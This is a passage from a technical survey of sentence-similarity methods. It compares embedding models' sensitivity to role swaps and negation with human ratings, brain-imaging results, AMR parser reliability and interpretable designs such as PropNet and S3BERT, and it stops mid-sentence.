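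In practice, however, the wording can't be held constant. Frias examined a deployed program meant to reject rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The program accepted any rewrite with a cosine of at least 0.60 and let through all 56 that changed the meaning. One, with a cosine of 0.96, changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug". Weakening "must" to "should" and changing a quantity were even harder to detect by cosine than negation.

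Explicit roles wouldn't automatically solve this. Role-by-role records of the two drug instructions would list the same participants and differ only in the verb. A reader would notice the difference, but the similarity score would depend on how far apart the vectors for "withhold" and "administer" are.

### Current embedding models

The weakness persists in the newer models tested, though it varies a lot between models and types of edit. The broadest recent test, *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026), extends Sentence Smith's method to more than 275 languages and dialects. The program edits an English sentence and compares both versions with a translation of the original. For example, a model should place the Romansh translation of "The doctor believes the treatment works" closer to that sentence than to "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". The role-swap rule exchanges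 the agent and the patient.

Accuracy averages the results for role swaps, negation, antonyms and hypernyms, and guessing would again give 50%.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| LaBSE | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 69.1% |

Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the leading models on the standard similarity benchmarks, came sixth here. LaBSE has roughly a tenth as many parameters. Size helped within the Qwen3 family, but several smaller encoders with different training matched or beat its largest model.

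These figures reflect more than sensitivity to meaning. Many of the languages have little text online, and a model can't reliably match sentences in a language it has barely been trained on. LaBSE was trained to match translations, which is very close to this task. That may be why it leads here even though it passed only 55% of Sentence Smith's ChatGPT items.

Negation was consistently the easiest edit in ALEE, while role swaps, antonyms and hypernyms were harder and about equally difficult. In Sentence Smith, negation was among the hardest. Frias's argument is a likely explanation for the difference. In Sentence Smith, the negated foil shares most of its words with the sentence it is compared with, and the paraphrase doesn't. In ALEE, both English sentences are compared with a translation, so neither has that advantage. The tests also used different models, which is another possible reason.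 Role swaps were still difficult in ALEE, where the foil had no advantage in wording.

Longer texts made the task harder. In one of ALEE's datasets, accuracy was 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, even though the edit changed only one sentence. Michail and colleagues judged all the foils they inspected in that dataset to be valid, but some role swaps elsewhere are nonsense, such as one in which a team forces the dark matter of a galaxy to darken.

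### Whether the vector contains the roles

A low cosine-based score can mean either that the vector lacks role information or that other information outweighs it. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) supports the view that the role information is present. In the experiment, a second model learned to reconstruct the embeddings of subject-verb-object sentences from lists of their words and roles. Certain nouns never appeared in certain roles in the training sentences. For instance, "professor" was never a subject.

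The reconstruction worked almost as well for these unseen combinations. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, it explained 96% of the variation between embeddings for familiar combinations and 94% for new ones. The embeddings therefore have a regular structure that a list of words and roles can describe. But most of that variation could come from which words appear, with roles adding little. That would fit the similarity tests, because swapping roles would then move the vector consistently but not very far.

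If the information is there, developers could try to give it more weight. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) does this for negation by training encoders on contrasting examples written by a language model. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral and colleagues, 2026) used a mixture of edits that included role swaps, and found that the encoders' retrieval generalized substantially worse. The researchers trained four encoders on questions and answers, then trained them again from the same starting point with about 24,000 additional examples. Each additional example paired a sentence with a near miss, such as a negated version or one with the roles swapped, and the encoder had to move the two apart.

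The extra examples made every encoder worse at finding relevant documents in new collections. Ranking quality fell by 8–9% for three small encoders and by 40% for a larger one. The encoders did give clearly lower similarities to negated sentences and sentences with changed spatial relations, but the improvement for changed roles and word order was less clear. Ralev and colleagues argue that this trade-off follows from using one vector and one cosine for everything. To group texts by topic, a model must keep "the dog bit the man" close to other texts about dogs and bites, which makes it hard to separate from "the man bit the dog".

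The experiment doesn't show that the trade-off is always this large. Training took only about four minutes per configuration. The additional examples also paired each sentence with itself as the correct match, so they taught the encoder what to push away but not which rewordings to keep close. DefSent's results on STS3k suggest that other kinds of training can increase sensitivity to structure with a smaller trade-off, at least on similarity ratings.

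Ralev and colleagues propose using embeddings only to find candidates and then checking each one with a second model. This verifier receives a grid of the cosines between every token in one sentence and every token in the other. MaxSim, a common way to summarise the grid, averages the best match for each token. It improves document ranking but gives role swaps very high scores, because every word in "the dog bit the man" has a close match in the swapped sentence. A small transformer that reads the whole grid can also use the positions of the matches. When two sentences have the same word order, the strong matches run along the diagonal, while in a swap some of them cross over.

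The transformer gave much lower scores to near misses than MaxSim did. But the test sentences came from the same generated collection as the training sentences. This setup resembles the random split in STS3k, where SentBERT also did well. A harder test would be to train the verifier on one type of edit and test it on another.

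## What people weigh when they judge similarity

On STS3k, role-by-role models match human ratings well when words change places, so people probably pay attention to roles too. Yang bases PropNet on the stronger psychological claim that readers break a sentence into propositions and store these in long-term memory as a network. Yang attributes this idea to Walter Kintsch and Teun van Dijk's 1978 model of text comprehension and to memory research from 1969. Yang also cites evidence that the effort of understanding a sentence depends more on its syntax, such as the number of verbs, than on its length, and takes this to mean that people process sentences in units of propositions.

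These are claims about reading and memory, and comparing two sentences is a different task. A reader could store "The dog bites the man" as a proposition and still find it very similar to "The man bites the dog" because both use the same words. Similarity ratings are more direct evidence of what people compare.

### Pairs that differ in one role

PropNet's difference vectors let a researcher sort sentence pairs by what changed. Yang looked for pairs in which each sentence has at most one verb and the vector has a single 2 (different) and zeros elsewhere. For example, "A man is speaking" and "A man is cooking" differ only in the action. The search produced 133 pairs of captions and news sentences, nearly all from STS-B. Yang combined four rare roles into "other" and added some pairs from the yearly SemEval tasks to that group.

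The table gives the average human rating for each group, on the scale from 0 to 5.

| What differs | Caption pairs | Mean rating | News pairs | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 24 | 1.40 | 6 | 1.83 |
| Subject | 12 | 1.55 | 10 | 1.99 |
| Object | 25 | 1.70 | 12 | 2.45 |
| Where | 21 | 2.71 | 9 | 2.60 |
| Other roles | 4 | 2.53 | 10 | 2.32 |

In captions, people rated pairs with a different action, subject or object about one point lower than pairs with a different place, and these differences are statistically significant. The figure for other roles is much less certain because it comes from only four pairs. It differs significantly from the figure for action, but not from those for subject and object. None of the differences in news are significant, but the groups are so small that the test could have missed a real one.

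Yang concludes that a different action, subject or object is a "sufficient condition" for people to judge two sentences not equivalent. The cut-off is a rating of 2.5, halfway between 2 (not equivalent, but sharing some details) and 3 (roughly equivalent). The data support only a tendency. All six averages are below 2.5, but a sufficient condition has to hold for every pair, and in Yang's list, 15 of the 89 pairs with a different action, subject or object are rated above 2.5. Ten of those are rated 3 or more. For example, "A man is dangling a mouse near a snake" and "A man is feeding a mice to a snake" scored 3.2.

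Some of the exceptions arise because PropNet's codes compare words, not the things they refer to. In one pair of headlines, the subjects are "Pak religious body" and "CII", two names for the same organisation, and people gave the pair a 3.0. The same problem affects places. People gave a 4.0 to a pair of captions in which two men fight "in a cow pasture" and "in a cattle pen". Six of the 21 caption pairs in the "where" group have phrases that could easily describe the same scene, and all six have ratings of at least 3.5. Without them, the group's average falls from 2.7 to about 2.2, which is still higher than the averages for action, subject and object, but by much less.

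What fills a role can matter more than which role it is. Nine of the 12 news pairs with different objects report attacks or disasters and differ in the number of people killed, such as "US drone strike kills 11 in Pakistan" and "US drone kills 16 in Pakistan". Their ratings average 2.8. The other three pairs name different countries or regions, as when the Indonesian president visits the UK in one headline and Australia in the other, and their ratings average 1.4. The high average for objects in news therefore comes mostly from death tolls. A fixed weight for each role can't capture this difference, so the role similarity would have to be higher for 11 and 16 deaths than for the UK and Australia.

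### Swaps, added details and the passive

Fodor and colleagues wrote the STS3k pairs themselves, so they could control what changed, unlike Yang, who had to use the pairs in the benchmarks. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and found that similarity fell steadily as the changes became larger. Pairs with one altered element scored about 0.6, and pairs in which four elements had changed places scored about 0.4. Both figures are probably relative to the average for pairs with added modifiers, because the researchers divided the ratings by that average in the chart that shows this decline.

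This pattern fits a theory that people judge similarity by counting how many parts of a sentence, such as its semantic roles, have changed. Counting shared words wouldn't produce this pattern, since swaps leave most words unchanged. But the pairs with one altered element don't isolate the effect of a single role, because their modifiers also changed.

Adding one modifier, such as a time, a place or an adjective, lowered the similarity rating by 0.216 on average, or about 1.3 points on the original 1-to-7 scale. The type of modifier made little difference. Each further modifier lowered the rating by less than it would have alone, so adding up the effects of single changes would overestimate how different a heavily modified sentence seems.

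Changing a sentence from active to passive lowered the rating by only 0.097, or about 0.6 points. "The dog bites the man" and "The man is bitten by the dog" are true in exactly the same situations, so a representation of truth conditions alone would be the same for both. Fodor and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to differences in emphasis and connotation. Raters may also have given lower ratings because they were instructed to consider the individual words as well as the overall idea. Some may also be reluctant to give the top score to two sentences that look different.

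AMR gives the active and passive versions the same graph, so Smatch gives them a perfect score. VerbNet-CN also scores them as identical if its labeller finds the same roles in both. Neither can reproduce the small drop in human ratings, but this should hardly affect their correlations with those ratings, because people also rank such pairs near the top. A designer who wanted to model the drop could record voice separately and give it a small weight. PropNet's main rules do distinguish the two versions, but only because they misplace the dog, so the difference gives no information about emphasis.

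Fodor and colleagues say their results can't show whether people use a few general roles such as agent and patient, roles tied to particular verbs, or frames for whole situations. These options roughly correspond to VerbNet, PropBank and FrameNet. The results also don't show that any of VerbNet-CN's eight roles exists in the mind.

### Evidence from brain activity

Ratings show what people do when asked to compare sentences. *When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025) looked for effects of sentence structure in people who were only reading. eLife published the study with its reviews, and the researchers revised it in May 2026.

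Researchers recruited 39 people at the University of Melbourne and analysed data from 30, after excluding seven for poor results on comprehension questions and two for moving too much. The participants read 108 sentences, four times each, in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. The sentences formed six groups of 18, with similar vocabulary within each group. One group started from "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and a swapped version had the director bringing the cameraman to the equipment.

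The researchers compared the models with the brain using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which has three steps:

1. For each participant, calculate how similar the patterns of brain activity are for every pair of sentences. With 108 sentences, there are 5,778 pairs.
2. Calculate each model's similarity score for the same pairs.
3. Correlate the two lists of scores. This study used Spearman correlation and controlled for differences in sentence length.

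A positive correlation means that sentences a model scores as similar also tend to produce similar brain activity. RSA needs only similarity scores, so it works for graphs as well as vectors.

The 918 pairs in which both sentences come from the same group are the most informative, because their words are similar. The table shows correlations for these pairs, multiplied by 100. The brain data come from the language network, a set of regions that respond to language. The ratings come from a separate online study with 502 participants.

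| Method | Brain activity | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −20.4 | 43.7 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −4.5 | 63.9 |
| Smatch | 4.7 | 53.3 |
| VerbNet-CN | 7.0 | 69.8 |

VerbNet-CN did best on both measures, although its lead over Smatch on brain activity wasn't statistically significant. Before the study, the researchers publicly predicted that VerbNet-CN would match brain activity better than the transformers, and that the transformers would match it better than the word average. GPT-4 assigned VerbNet-CN's roles for this study, so manual corrections can't explain the result.

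The correlations with brain activity are very small. VerbNet-CN's correlation of 0.07 means that its ranking accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in the brain ranking. Individual fMRI recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score far below 1. The differences between the models are better evidence than their absolute scores.

### How far the brain results support roles

The journal's assessment called the finding "valuable" and the evidence "solid", but noted that the sentences were highly controlled. One reviewer still had reservations after the revision. Across all 5,778 pairs, where both words and structure vary, one of the transformers matched brain activity better than any other model. Explicit roles give an advantage only when the words are nearly constant, as in STS3k.

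The same reviewer was concerned about the effects of simply seeing the sentences. Smatch's correlation was highest in the visual cortex, which processes features such as the shapes and length of the text. When Fodor and colleagues controlled for activity there, the models' ranking stayed the same, but the reviewer noted that the structural models' correlations in other regions became smaller.

How a method compares structures also matters. Smatch correlated positively with brain activity, but a Weisfeiler-Leman metric applied to the same AMR graphs did much worse. AMR-CN, which did well on STS3k, also had a low correlation. The researchers suspect that it extracts roles from the graph too crudely. The results therefore support two particular combinations of structure and scoring rule, but don't show that explicit structure matches brain activity in general.

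A reviewer of *When word order matters* pointed out that a low RSA correlation doesn't show that transformers lack information about syntax, and the researchers agreed. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the sentence pairs directly, its ratings had a correlation of 83.8 with those of humans, higher than any model in the table.

Human ratings had almost no correlation with brain activity for the 918 pairs, which is the most puzzling result. Different groups of raters agreed closely, so unreliable ratings can't explain it. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too different. Participants in the scanner read one sentence at a time, while a separate group of raters saw many similar pairs and had instructions to compare the words. Seeing so many swaps may also have changed how they rated.

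This weakens the case that the brain activity measured in the study explains the similarity ratings. VerbNet-CN correlates with both, but it probably captures something different in each. The study offers some evidence that brain activity during reading reflects sentence structure, but little evidence that the same activity determines how people rate similarity.

The ratings suggest that people weigh both words and roles. The word average and OpenAI's embeddings gave swapped pairs higher similarities than people did, while VerbNet-CN and Smatch gave them lower ones. A model of human judgment would therefore have to be less sensitive to roles than VerbNet-CN.

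### Modelling people and building a tool

A model can predict human ratings well without explaining them. GPT-4's ratings were the most accurate, but they don't show how much people care about the agent or the place. With VerbNet-CN, a researcher can change the weight of one role and see whether the scores match human ratings better. *When word order matters* defends such models on these grounds, as scientific tools that can be useful even when they predict no better than transformers. PropNet is similarly useful despite its poor similarity scores, because its codes made it easy to find the 133 pairs and see which ones contradict Yang's conclusion.

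Matching human ratings can also be the wrong goal for a practical tool. People gave a 2.8 to two headlines, one in which Saudi Arabia "gets" a seat on the UN Security Council and one in which it "rejects" the seat. They gave only a 2.5 to captions of a woman slicing a potato and a woman slicing a carrot. A program that reproduced these ratings would treat the headlines as more alike than the captions, which would be a serious fault in a tool for checking whether two news reports agree. Such a tool would need to put much more weight on the verb than these raters did. It should also ignore the difference between active and passive, even though people lower their ratings for it.

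## Reading the structure and tracing errors

PropNet keeps a readable result from every step, so a developer can trace a wrong score back to the step that caused it. Embeddings have no such steps to inspect, although several methods can show which words contributed most to a score.

### Following one wrong score

PropNet records "wallop" as the subject of "close" in the headline "Blizzard wallops US Northeast, closes road". People would probably rate this headline close to 5 for similarity with the invented sentence "A blizzard hits the US Northeast and closes a road", but PropNet would give the pair a low score. Yang reports only the wrong subject and attributes it to spaCy. The other details below follow from PropNet's rules, assuming that spaCy mistook "wallops" for a plural noun.

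1. *Score.* The developer follows the decision tree's questions to see which codes led to the score. Many of the codes are 2, including all 24 for the second proposition.
2. *Word comparison.* The developer looks up the words behind the codes. The program has compared "close" with "hit", "wallop" with "blizzard" and "road" with "Northeast". These words do differ in meaning, so Doubao's scores aren't the problem. The other 24 codes are filler, because the headline has only one proposition.
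3. *Roles.* The developer compares the record with the headline. The blizzard closed the road, so the subject is wrong. But PropNet's rule simply takes the word that spaCy labels as the subject, so the rule isn't the problem either.
4. *Splitting.* The headline describes two events, so it should have two propositions. The program splits only sentences with at least two verbs, so it must have found just one.
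5. *Parser.* spaCy's output shows "wallops" as a noun and as the subject of "closes". The audit ends here, because a reader can't follow how spaCy chose those labels.

The developer can test this diagnosis by correcting the tag and rerunning the later steps. The headline then has two propositions, and the program matches "blizzard closes road" in both sentences. Only "wallops" and "hits" could still get a code above 0. The one wrong tag therefore caused more than two dozen codes.

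Other errors occur even though every step looks correct. "You should do it" and "You can do it" are among the pairs on which PropNet's scores were furthest from the human ratings. The roles are right, the words in them are identical, and all the codes are 0. To find the problem, the developer has to notice that "should" and "can" are missing from the records, which is harder than noticing a wrong label.

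### Which errors a developer could repair

Yang looked for the causes of PropNet's worst errors on news and forum sentences. The table sorts the main examples by cause. Yang suggested some of the repairs, and the others follow from how the program works.

| Sentence or pair | What goes wrong | Cause | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blizzard wallops US Northeast, closes road | "Wallop" becomes the subject of "close" | Parser error | Use a parser trained on headlines |
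| Coroner: Whitney Houston died in bathtub | The record doesn't show that this is the coroner's claim | Parser error and no rule for the colon | Replace the colon with "says" before parsing |
| One child is in serious condition (shortened) | The condition becomes a place | Missing category | Add a category for states |
| You should do it / You can do it | The records are identical | Missing category | Add modal verbs |
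| It's not a good idea / It's a good question | The record leaves out "not" | Missing category | Add negation |
| There are two things to consider / A couple things to consider | "There are" prevents a proper match | Matching rule | Remove "there are" before comparing |
| bitcoin haul / bitcoins | The program can't tell how close the terms are | Missing world knowledge | Compare whole phrases |

Errors involving modal verbs and negation are the easiest to fix. spaCy already labels these words, so the developer would only need to record and compare them and retrain the decision trees. A category for states is harder to add, because "in serious condition" and "in Springdale" begin with the same preposition. PropNet already uses WordNet to distinguish physical entities from concepts, so a new rule could classify "in" followed by a concept as a state. But this rule would also classify "in July"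 as a state unless the developer added an exception for times.

A developer can retrain spaCy, replace it or change the text it receives, but can't correct its decisions by editing a rule. Changing the text can cause new errors. Replacing the colon with "says" works in the coroner example, but would turn "Update: road closed" into "Update says road closed".

World knowledge is the hardest to supply because new names and terms keep appearing in the news. Doubao may well be able to define "bitcoin haul", but PropNet queries it only about single words. Sending it whole phrases might fix the error, though the results would then depend more on a model that readers can't inspect.

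These examples partly support Rudin's claim that people can improve interpretable models because they can see what is wrong. Yang found specific causes and could suggest repairs, but didn't test whether the repairs raise the score. Yang also didn't count the errors of each type, so it isn't clear which repair would help most.

### Where the errors are concentrated

Yang also broke down the results on the STS-B test set by type of text and number of verbs. The table shows Spearman correlations multiplied by 100, with the number of pairs in brackets. It leaves out the pairs that PropNet couldn't process.

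| Type of text | All pairs | At most one verb per sentence | At least one sentence with two verbs, none with more | At least one sentence with three or more verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 65.12 (616) | 70.41 (484) | 43.15 (120) | 28.09 (12) |
| News | 36.80 (411) | 40.37 (207) | 18.15 (124) | 20.22 (80) |
| Forums | 19.98 (212) | 43.53 (91) | 26.70 (69) | −0.04 (52) |
| All | 47.41 (1,239) | 59.76 (782) | 26.11 (313) | 23.13 (144) |

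PropNet does much worse when a sentence has more than one verb, which suggests problems with splitting sentences or matching propositions. Such sentences appear in 21% of caption pairs, 50% of news pairs and 57% of forum pairs. But they don't fully explain why scores differ between types of text, because among pairs with at most one verb per sentence, PropNet scores 70 on captions and only 40 to 44 on news and forum posts. Splitting can't cause those errors, so missing categories and world knowledge probably matter too.

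A researcher could make the same table for any model, including an embedding model, because STS-B labels each pair by type of text and any parser can count the verbs. The table would show, for example, if an embedding model did badly on forum posts. With PropNet, the developer can then open a low-scoring pair and check the splitting, roles and word codes separately, but an embedding model has no separate parts for these tasks. The usual repair is to train it on more examples, which can make it worse at other tasks, as Ralev and colleagues found with document retrieval.

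### Matching the tokens of two sentences

Some methods recover part of an explanation from an embedding model. One approach keeps a vector for every token and matches tokens between the two sentences being compared. Opitz and colleagues describe two well-known examples, ColBERT for searching documents and BERTScore for evaluating machine translation.

ColBERT finds the best match in a document for each token in a query, and adds up the similarities of these matches:

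score(x, y) = Σₜ maxⱼ (xₜ · yⱼ)

Here xₜ is the vector of a query token and yⱼ is the vector of a document token. A reader can see which document token each query token matched and how much that match added to the score.

BERTScore averages the best matches in each direction, then combines the two averages with the F-score formula that Smatch uses. In an invented example, it compares "dog bites man" with "hound bites", and the best matches are 0.80 for "dog" and "hound", 0.95 for "bites" and "bites", and 0.30 for "man" and "hound". The average is 0.68 from the longer sentence and 0.88 from the shorter one, which gives an F-score of 0.77. The difference between the averages shows that the longer sentence contains something the shorter one lacks, and the low match for "man" shows that it is the man.

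These matches are part of how the scores are computed, so ColBERT and BERTScore meet part of the definition of interpretable by design. But by the last layer, the vector for "dog" also contains information from the words around it, so a strong match between two tokens may partly reflect their contexts. Opitz and colleagues warn that this can mislead people who inspect the matches. Role-swap pairs are a problem for this kind of scoring, as they are for MaxSim.

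### Dividing a score among word pairs

Attribution methods explain the score of an ordinary embedding model, which represents each sentence as one vector. Dividing the score among word pairs is simple when the sentence vector is an average of word vectors, but much harder for a transformer, which mixes the words in many layers.

Integrated Jacobians, one of the two methods that Opitz and colleagues describe, compares each sentence with a reference input that carries no information. It moves from the reference to the sentence in small steps. At each step, it measures how much a small change in each input feature would change each number in the embedding. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. The method averages the tables for each sentence, then combines the two averages into a grid with one contribution for each pair of tokens.

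In the exact version, the contributions must add up to the similarity score. In an example with 50 steps, the score was 0.618 and the sum of the contributions differed from it by 0.001. But this version requires developers to adjust and fine-tune the model, so the explanation applies to the adjusted model. An approximate version works on unmodified models, and its results correlate with those of the exact one.

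The other method, BiLRP, starts from the finished embedding and works back through the network. At each layer, it uses fixed rules to divide the value of each embedding number among the layer's inputs. It does this for both sentences and multiplies the results to get a similar grid.

Both methods require a lot of computation because they need two backward passes through the network for each number in the embedding. Baidya gives a range of 384 to 2,560 numbers per embedding, so explaining one score would take 768 to 5,120 passes.

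If an embedding model also scored the blizzard pair too low, a small contribution from "wallops" and "hits" in such a grid might suggest that the model hasn't learned the less common verb. But the grid doesn't record who closed the road, so a developer couldn't check that role or correct it and rerun the comparison. Opitz and colleagues also recommend treating each method as a separate piece of evidence, since none is guaranteed to be faithful.

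### When a readable graph is wrong

Errors in an explicit structure are visible only to someone who checks it, because the program uses a wrong subject just as it would a correct one. A good similarity score is weak evidence that the structures are correct, since a parser error can leave the score unchanged. If spaCy made the same mistake in two headlines about the blizzard, their records would match and PropNet could give the right score from incorrect structures.

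Developers usually measure errors in AMR parsers with Smatch, which can miss serious mistakes because it counts every triple equally. *An Incremental Parser for Abstract Meaning Representation* (2016) gives an example in which a parse that labels nearly every relation ARG0 scores 78 out of 100, while one that fails only on names scores 56. If a parser labelled both the dog and the man as ARG0 in "The dog bit the man", a reader could not tell from the parse who bit whom.

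By 2022, the best parsers agreed with human-made graphs about as well as human annotators agreed with each other, as measured by Smatch. Opitz and Frank (2022), in *Better Smatch = Better Parser?*, asked an experienced annotator to judge 800 graphs from two such parsers. The annotator accepted a graph if it deviated at most very slightly from the sentence's meaning. On news and similar texts, 62% of each parser's graphs were acceptable. On *The Little Prince*, the figures were 58% and 69%. One rejected graph had a Smatch score of 0.88 even though it left out that an odd little voice had woken the narrator. The study had only one annotator. It also used sentences on which the parsers disagreed, which are probably harder than average, so the acceptance rates could be too low for ordinary text.

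Groschwitz, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *AMR Parsing is Far from Solved*, tested three parsers on 36 specific problems. Their test suite, GrAPES, often checks only the relevant part of the graph. The table gives the average results for AMRBart, the best of the three, which had a Smatch score of 84.

| Group of problems | Example | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right sense of a word | "He used the tool" | 89 |
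| Names, dates and similar items | "Capitol Hill" | 88 |
| Attaching phrases and participants correctly | "Sophie knew the journalist with the telescope" | 65 |
| Unusually long or deeply nested structures | "You knew that I said that the men left" | 59 |
| Rare and unseen words | "centrifuge" | 38 |
| Pronouns that depend on context | "Obama's VP said the president forgot his coat" | 36 |

Some of these errors affect roles directly. In "I fell", the speaker is the subject, but AMR labels the speaker ARG1. AMRBart got this kind of relation right 71% of the time. In many of the failures, the graph lacked one of the two words involved. When both were present, about 90% were correct, compared with about 69% for phrases such as "with the telescope".

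Newer evidence suggests that parser errors are still common. Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, tested six public parsers released between 2020 and 2024. The parsers' Smatch scores ranged from 77 to 84, with a 2021 parser scoring highest. Two general language models, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-14B, scored only 12 and 9 without training for the task. Both are fairly small, so these results don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

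High average scores can also hide weaknesses on particular types of text. The best Uniform Meaning Representation parser that Markle and colleagues tested scored 91 on Smatch++, but most of its test sentences came from sessions of the video game Minecraft. It misread "Yes, even flowers have thorns" by turning "even" into "even if" and leaving out "have". A weaker system kept "have" but swapped its roles, so in its graph thorns have flowers. Even specialists can miss a swapped role in a graph this short, since Markle and colleagues call the role of "thorn" there correct, although it is the opposite of the role in their reference graph.

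### Warning the reader about bad parses

A warning about unreliable graphs would help readers decide which ones to check. *Automatic Accuracy Prediction for AMR Parsing* (2019) trained a model to predict a parse's accuracy from the sentence and the parse. Opitz and Frank point out that such predictions estimate the Smatch score, so, like Smatch, they handle small but serious errors poorly.

Kumar and colleagues tried a different warning sign, strong disagreement among a parser's candidate graphs for a sentence, which might mean that the parser's first choice is wrong. They removed the sentences with the most disagreement and measured how much the average quality of the remaining graphs improved. On their scale, 1 means the method removes the worst graphs first, and 0 means it does no better than removing graphs at random.

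The parser with the most reliable warnings averaged only 0.265. Reliability generally fell when the parsers produced more candidate graphs, and for one parser it dropped below zero with ten candidates. Disagreement can therefore help a reader choose which graphs to check first, but many bad graphs will come without a warning. Kumar and colleagues judged quality by comparing each graph with a reference graph, so their results may miss some errors that a human reader would notice.

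### Testing explanations against people

SemEval included a pilot task on interpretable similarity in 2015 and a full task in 2016. In both, sentences are divided into short phrases, called chunks, and programs must link the chunks that correspond. For the 2016 task, annotators linked the chunks in 1,125 pairs of news headlines and 1,125 pairs of image captions.

In *Logic Constrained Pointer Networks for Interpretable Textual Similarity*, Maji, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to match each chunk in one sentence with a chunk in the other, or with none. They also wrote two rules that favour links between related words and between words in similar grammatical positions. Measured against the annotators' links, the model's links had an F-score of 97.7 on headlines and 96.3 on captions. The model still scored about 95 to 96 when trained on one type of text and tested on the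 other. It received sentences already divided into chunks, so chunking errors didn't affect the results.

Linked chunks don't fully explain a similarity score. One of the rules links antonyms as well as synonyms. A program could also link every chunk in "The dog bites the man" to an identical chunk in "The man bites the dog", and a reader would have to notice that the links cross to see that the meanings differ. The links may also have little to do with how another model computed its score.

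There is even less evidence that explanations help people. Maji and colleagues' scores show that a program can reproduce annotators' links, but not that those links help anyone find a mistake. A direct test would give people right and wrong similarity scores, some with explanations and some without, and compare how many errors they found and how long they took in each case. Yang, who traced PropNet's errors, had designed the system and knew its rules. A user without that knowledge might find fewer errors.

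## Learned embeddings with interpretable parts

Learned embeddings score far higher than explicit structures on the standard benchmarks, so several research groups have kept the embedding and tried to make parts of it readable. S3BERT reserves blocks of numbers in the embedding for aspects of meaning such as negation. Other systems compare sentences phrase by phrase, or replace the numbers with answers to yes/no questions. These systems keep much of the original embeddings' accuracy, but their readable parts rarely show who did what to whom.

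### How S3BERT divides an embedding

Opitz and Frank (2022), in *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, started from a small SBERT model whose embeddings have 384 numbers. They reserved 15 blocks of 16 numbers, called sub-embeddings, for 15 aspects of meaning. They left the remaining 144 numbers, called the residual, for everything else.

Each block is trained to approximate one AMR metric. Three of the metrics (Smatch, WLK and WWLK) compare whole graphs. Eight compare one aspect, such as semantic roles, negation or quantifiers, and four compare a prominent node, such as the root. To compare two sentences on negation, the program takes the cosine between their negation blocks. The overall similarity is still the cosine between the full embeddings.

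Training minimises the sum of two losses. The decomposition loss ties each block to its metric:

L_decomp = (1/15) × Σₖ (Mₖ − βₖ × cos(Fₖ, F′ₖ))²

Mₖ is the score that metric k gives the two AMR graphs, Fₖ and F′ₖ are the matching blocks of the two embeddings, and βₖ is a learned scaling factor. Suppose the negation metric gives 0 for "The dog bites the man" and "The dog does not bite the man", while the cosine between the negation blocks is 0.6 and β is 1. The squared error is 0.36, and training changes the encoder to bring the cosine closer to 0.

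The consistency loss ties the overall similarity to that of the original model:

L_cons = (cos(e₀, e₀′) − cos(e, e′))²

Here e₀ and e₀′ are the embeddings from an unchanged copy of SBERT, and e and e′ are those from S3BERT. If SBERT gives a pair a similarity of 0.90 and S3BERT gives it 0.80, the loss is 0.01.

Opitz and Frank collected 1.5 million pairs of similar sentences, including image captions and duplicate questions from Quora. Parsing them took about three weeks on one graphics card, and calculating the metrics took another three days. Once trained, S3BERT doesn't need a parser and compares 1,000 pairs in about a second. With Smatch, parsing the pairs takes 31 minutes and comparing them takes 49 seconds.

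The table shows how well the scores agree with human ratings (Spearman correlation multiplied by 100). The last column uses pairs of arguments on 28 controversial topics, such as fracking.

| Model | STS-B | SICK | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 83.1 | 78.9 | 54.2 |
| S3BERT | 83.7 | 79.1 | 56.4 |
| S3BERT without the consistency loss | 51.7 | 58.1 | 28.2 |
| Smatch | 57.2 | 59.1 | – |
| WWLK | 62.5 | 64.7 | – |

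S3BERT loses no accuracy, and its small gains on STS-B and the arguments are statistically significant. When trained without the consistency loss, it does no better than Smatch.

Some blocks match their metrics better than others. Opitz and Frank measured this on 2,500 new sentence pairs and compared each block with SBERT's whole embedding.

| Aspect | SBERT's whole embedding | S3BERT's block |
|---|---|---|
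| Quantifiers | 11.5 | 74.6 |
| Predicates | 46.0 | 66.4 |
| Semantic roles | 48.3 | 60.8 |
| Named entities | −14.4 | 51.1 |
| Coreference | 23.2 | 43.3 |
| Negation | −2.0 | 33.0 |

The negation block is the weakest of these six, and dropping the consistency loss raises its correlation only to 34.5. This may be because the metric gives a perfect score whenever neither sentence contains a negation. Most pairs are then probably tied, so there is little ranking to match.

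### How much the blocks explain

Some blocks give useful explanations. S3BERT gives "two cats are looking at a window" and "a white cat looking out of a window" a similarity of 0.72, but people rated the pair only 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The quantifier blocks have a cosine of −0.15, which suggests that people rated the pair lower because the sentences mention different numbers of cats.

Comparing each block with human ratings can also suggest what raters care about. On the arguments, the predicate block alone had a correlation of 61.3 with human ratings, and the quantifier block had almost none. But these figures can't come from the same sample as the 56.4 for the full embedding. The residual's correlation is 96.7 with the overall score and 26.1 with human ratings, so on the same pairs, the overall score's correlation with human ratings couldn't be as high as 56.4.

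A reader can interpret a block only by comparing it with the same block from another sentence. The 16 numbers in a negation block don't show whether the sentence contains a negation. The role block gives one similarity for all the roles, so it can't show whether the agent or the patient changed. Individual scores can also be wrong. The negation blocks for "The cat scratches itself" and "The cat scratches another cat" have a similarity of only 0.56, although neither sentence contains a negation.

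The residual has no readable meaning, yet its similarity alone ranks sentence pairs in almost the same order as the full embedding. On STS-B, it has a correlation of 99.3 with S3BERT's overall score. Its correlation with human ratings is 83.3, compared with 83.7 for the full embedding.

The overall cosine does divide exactly into contributions from the 15 blocks and the residual:

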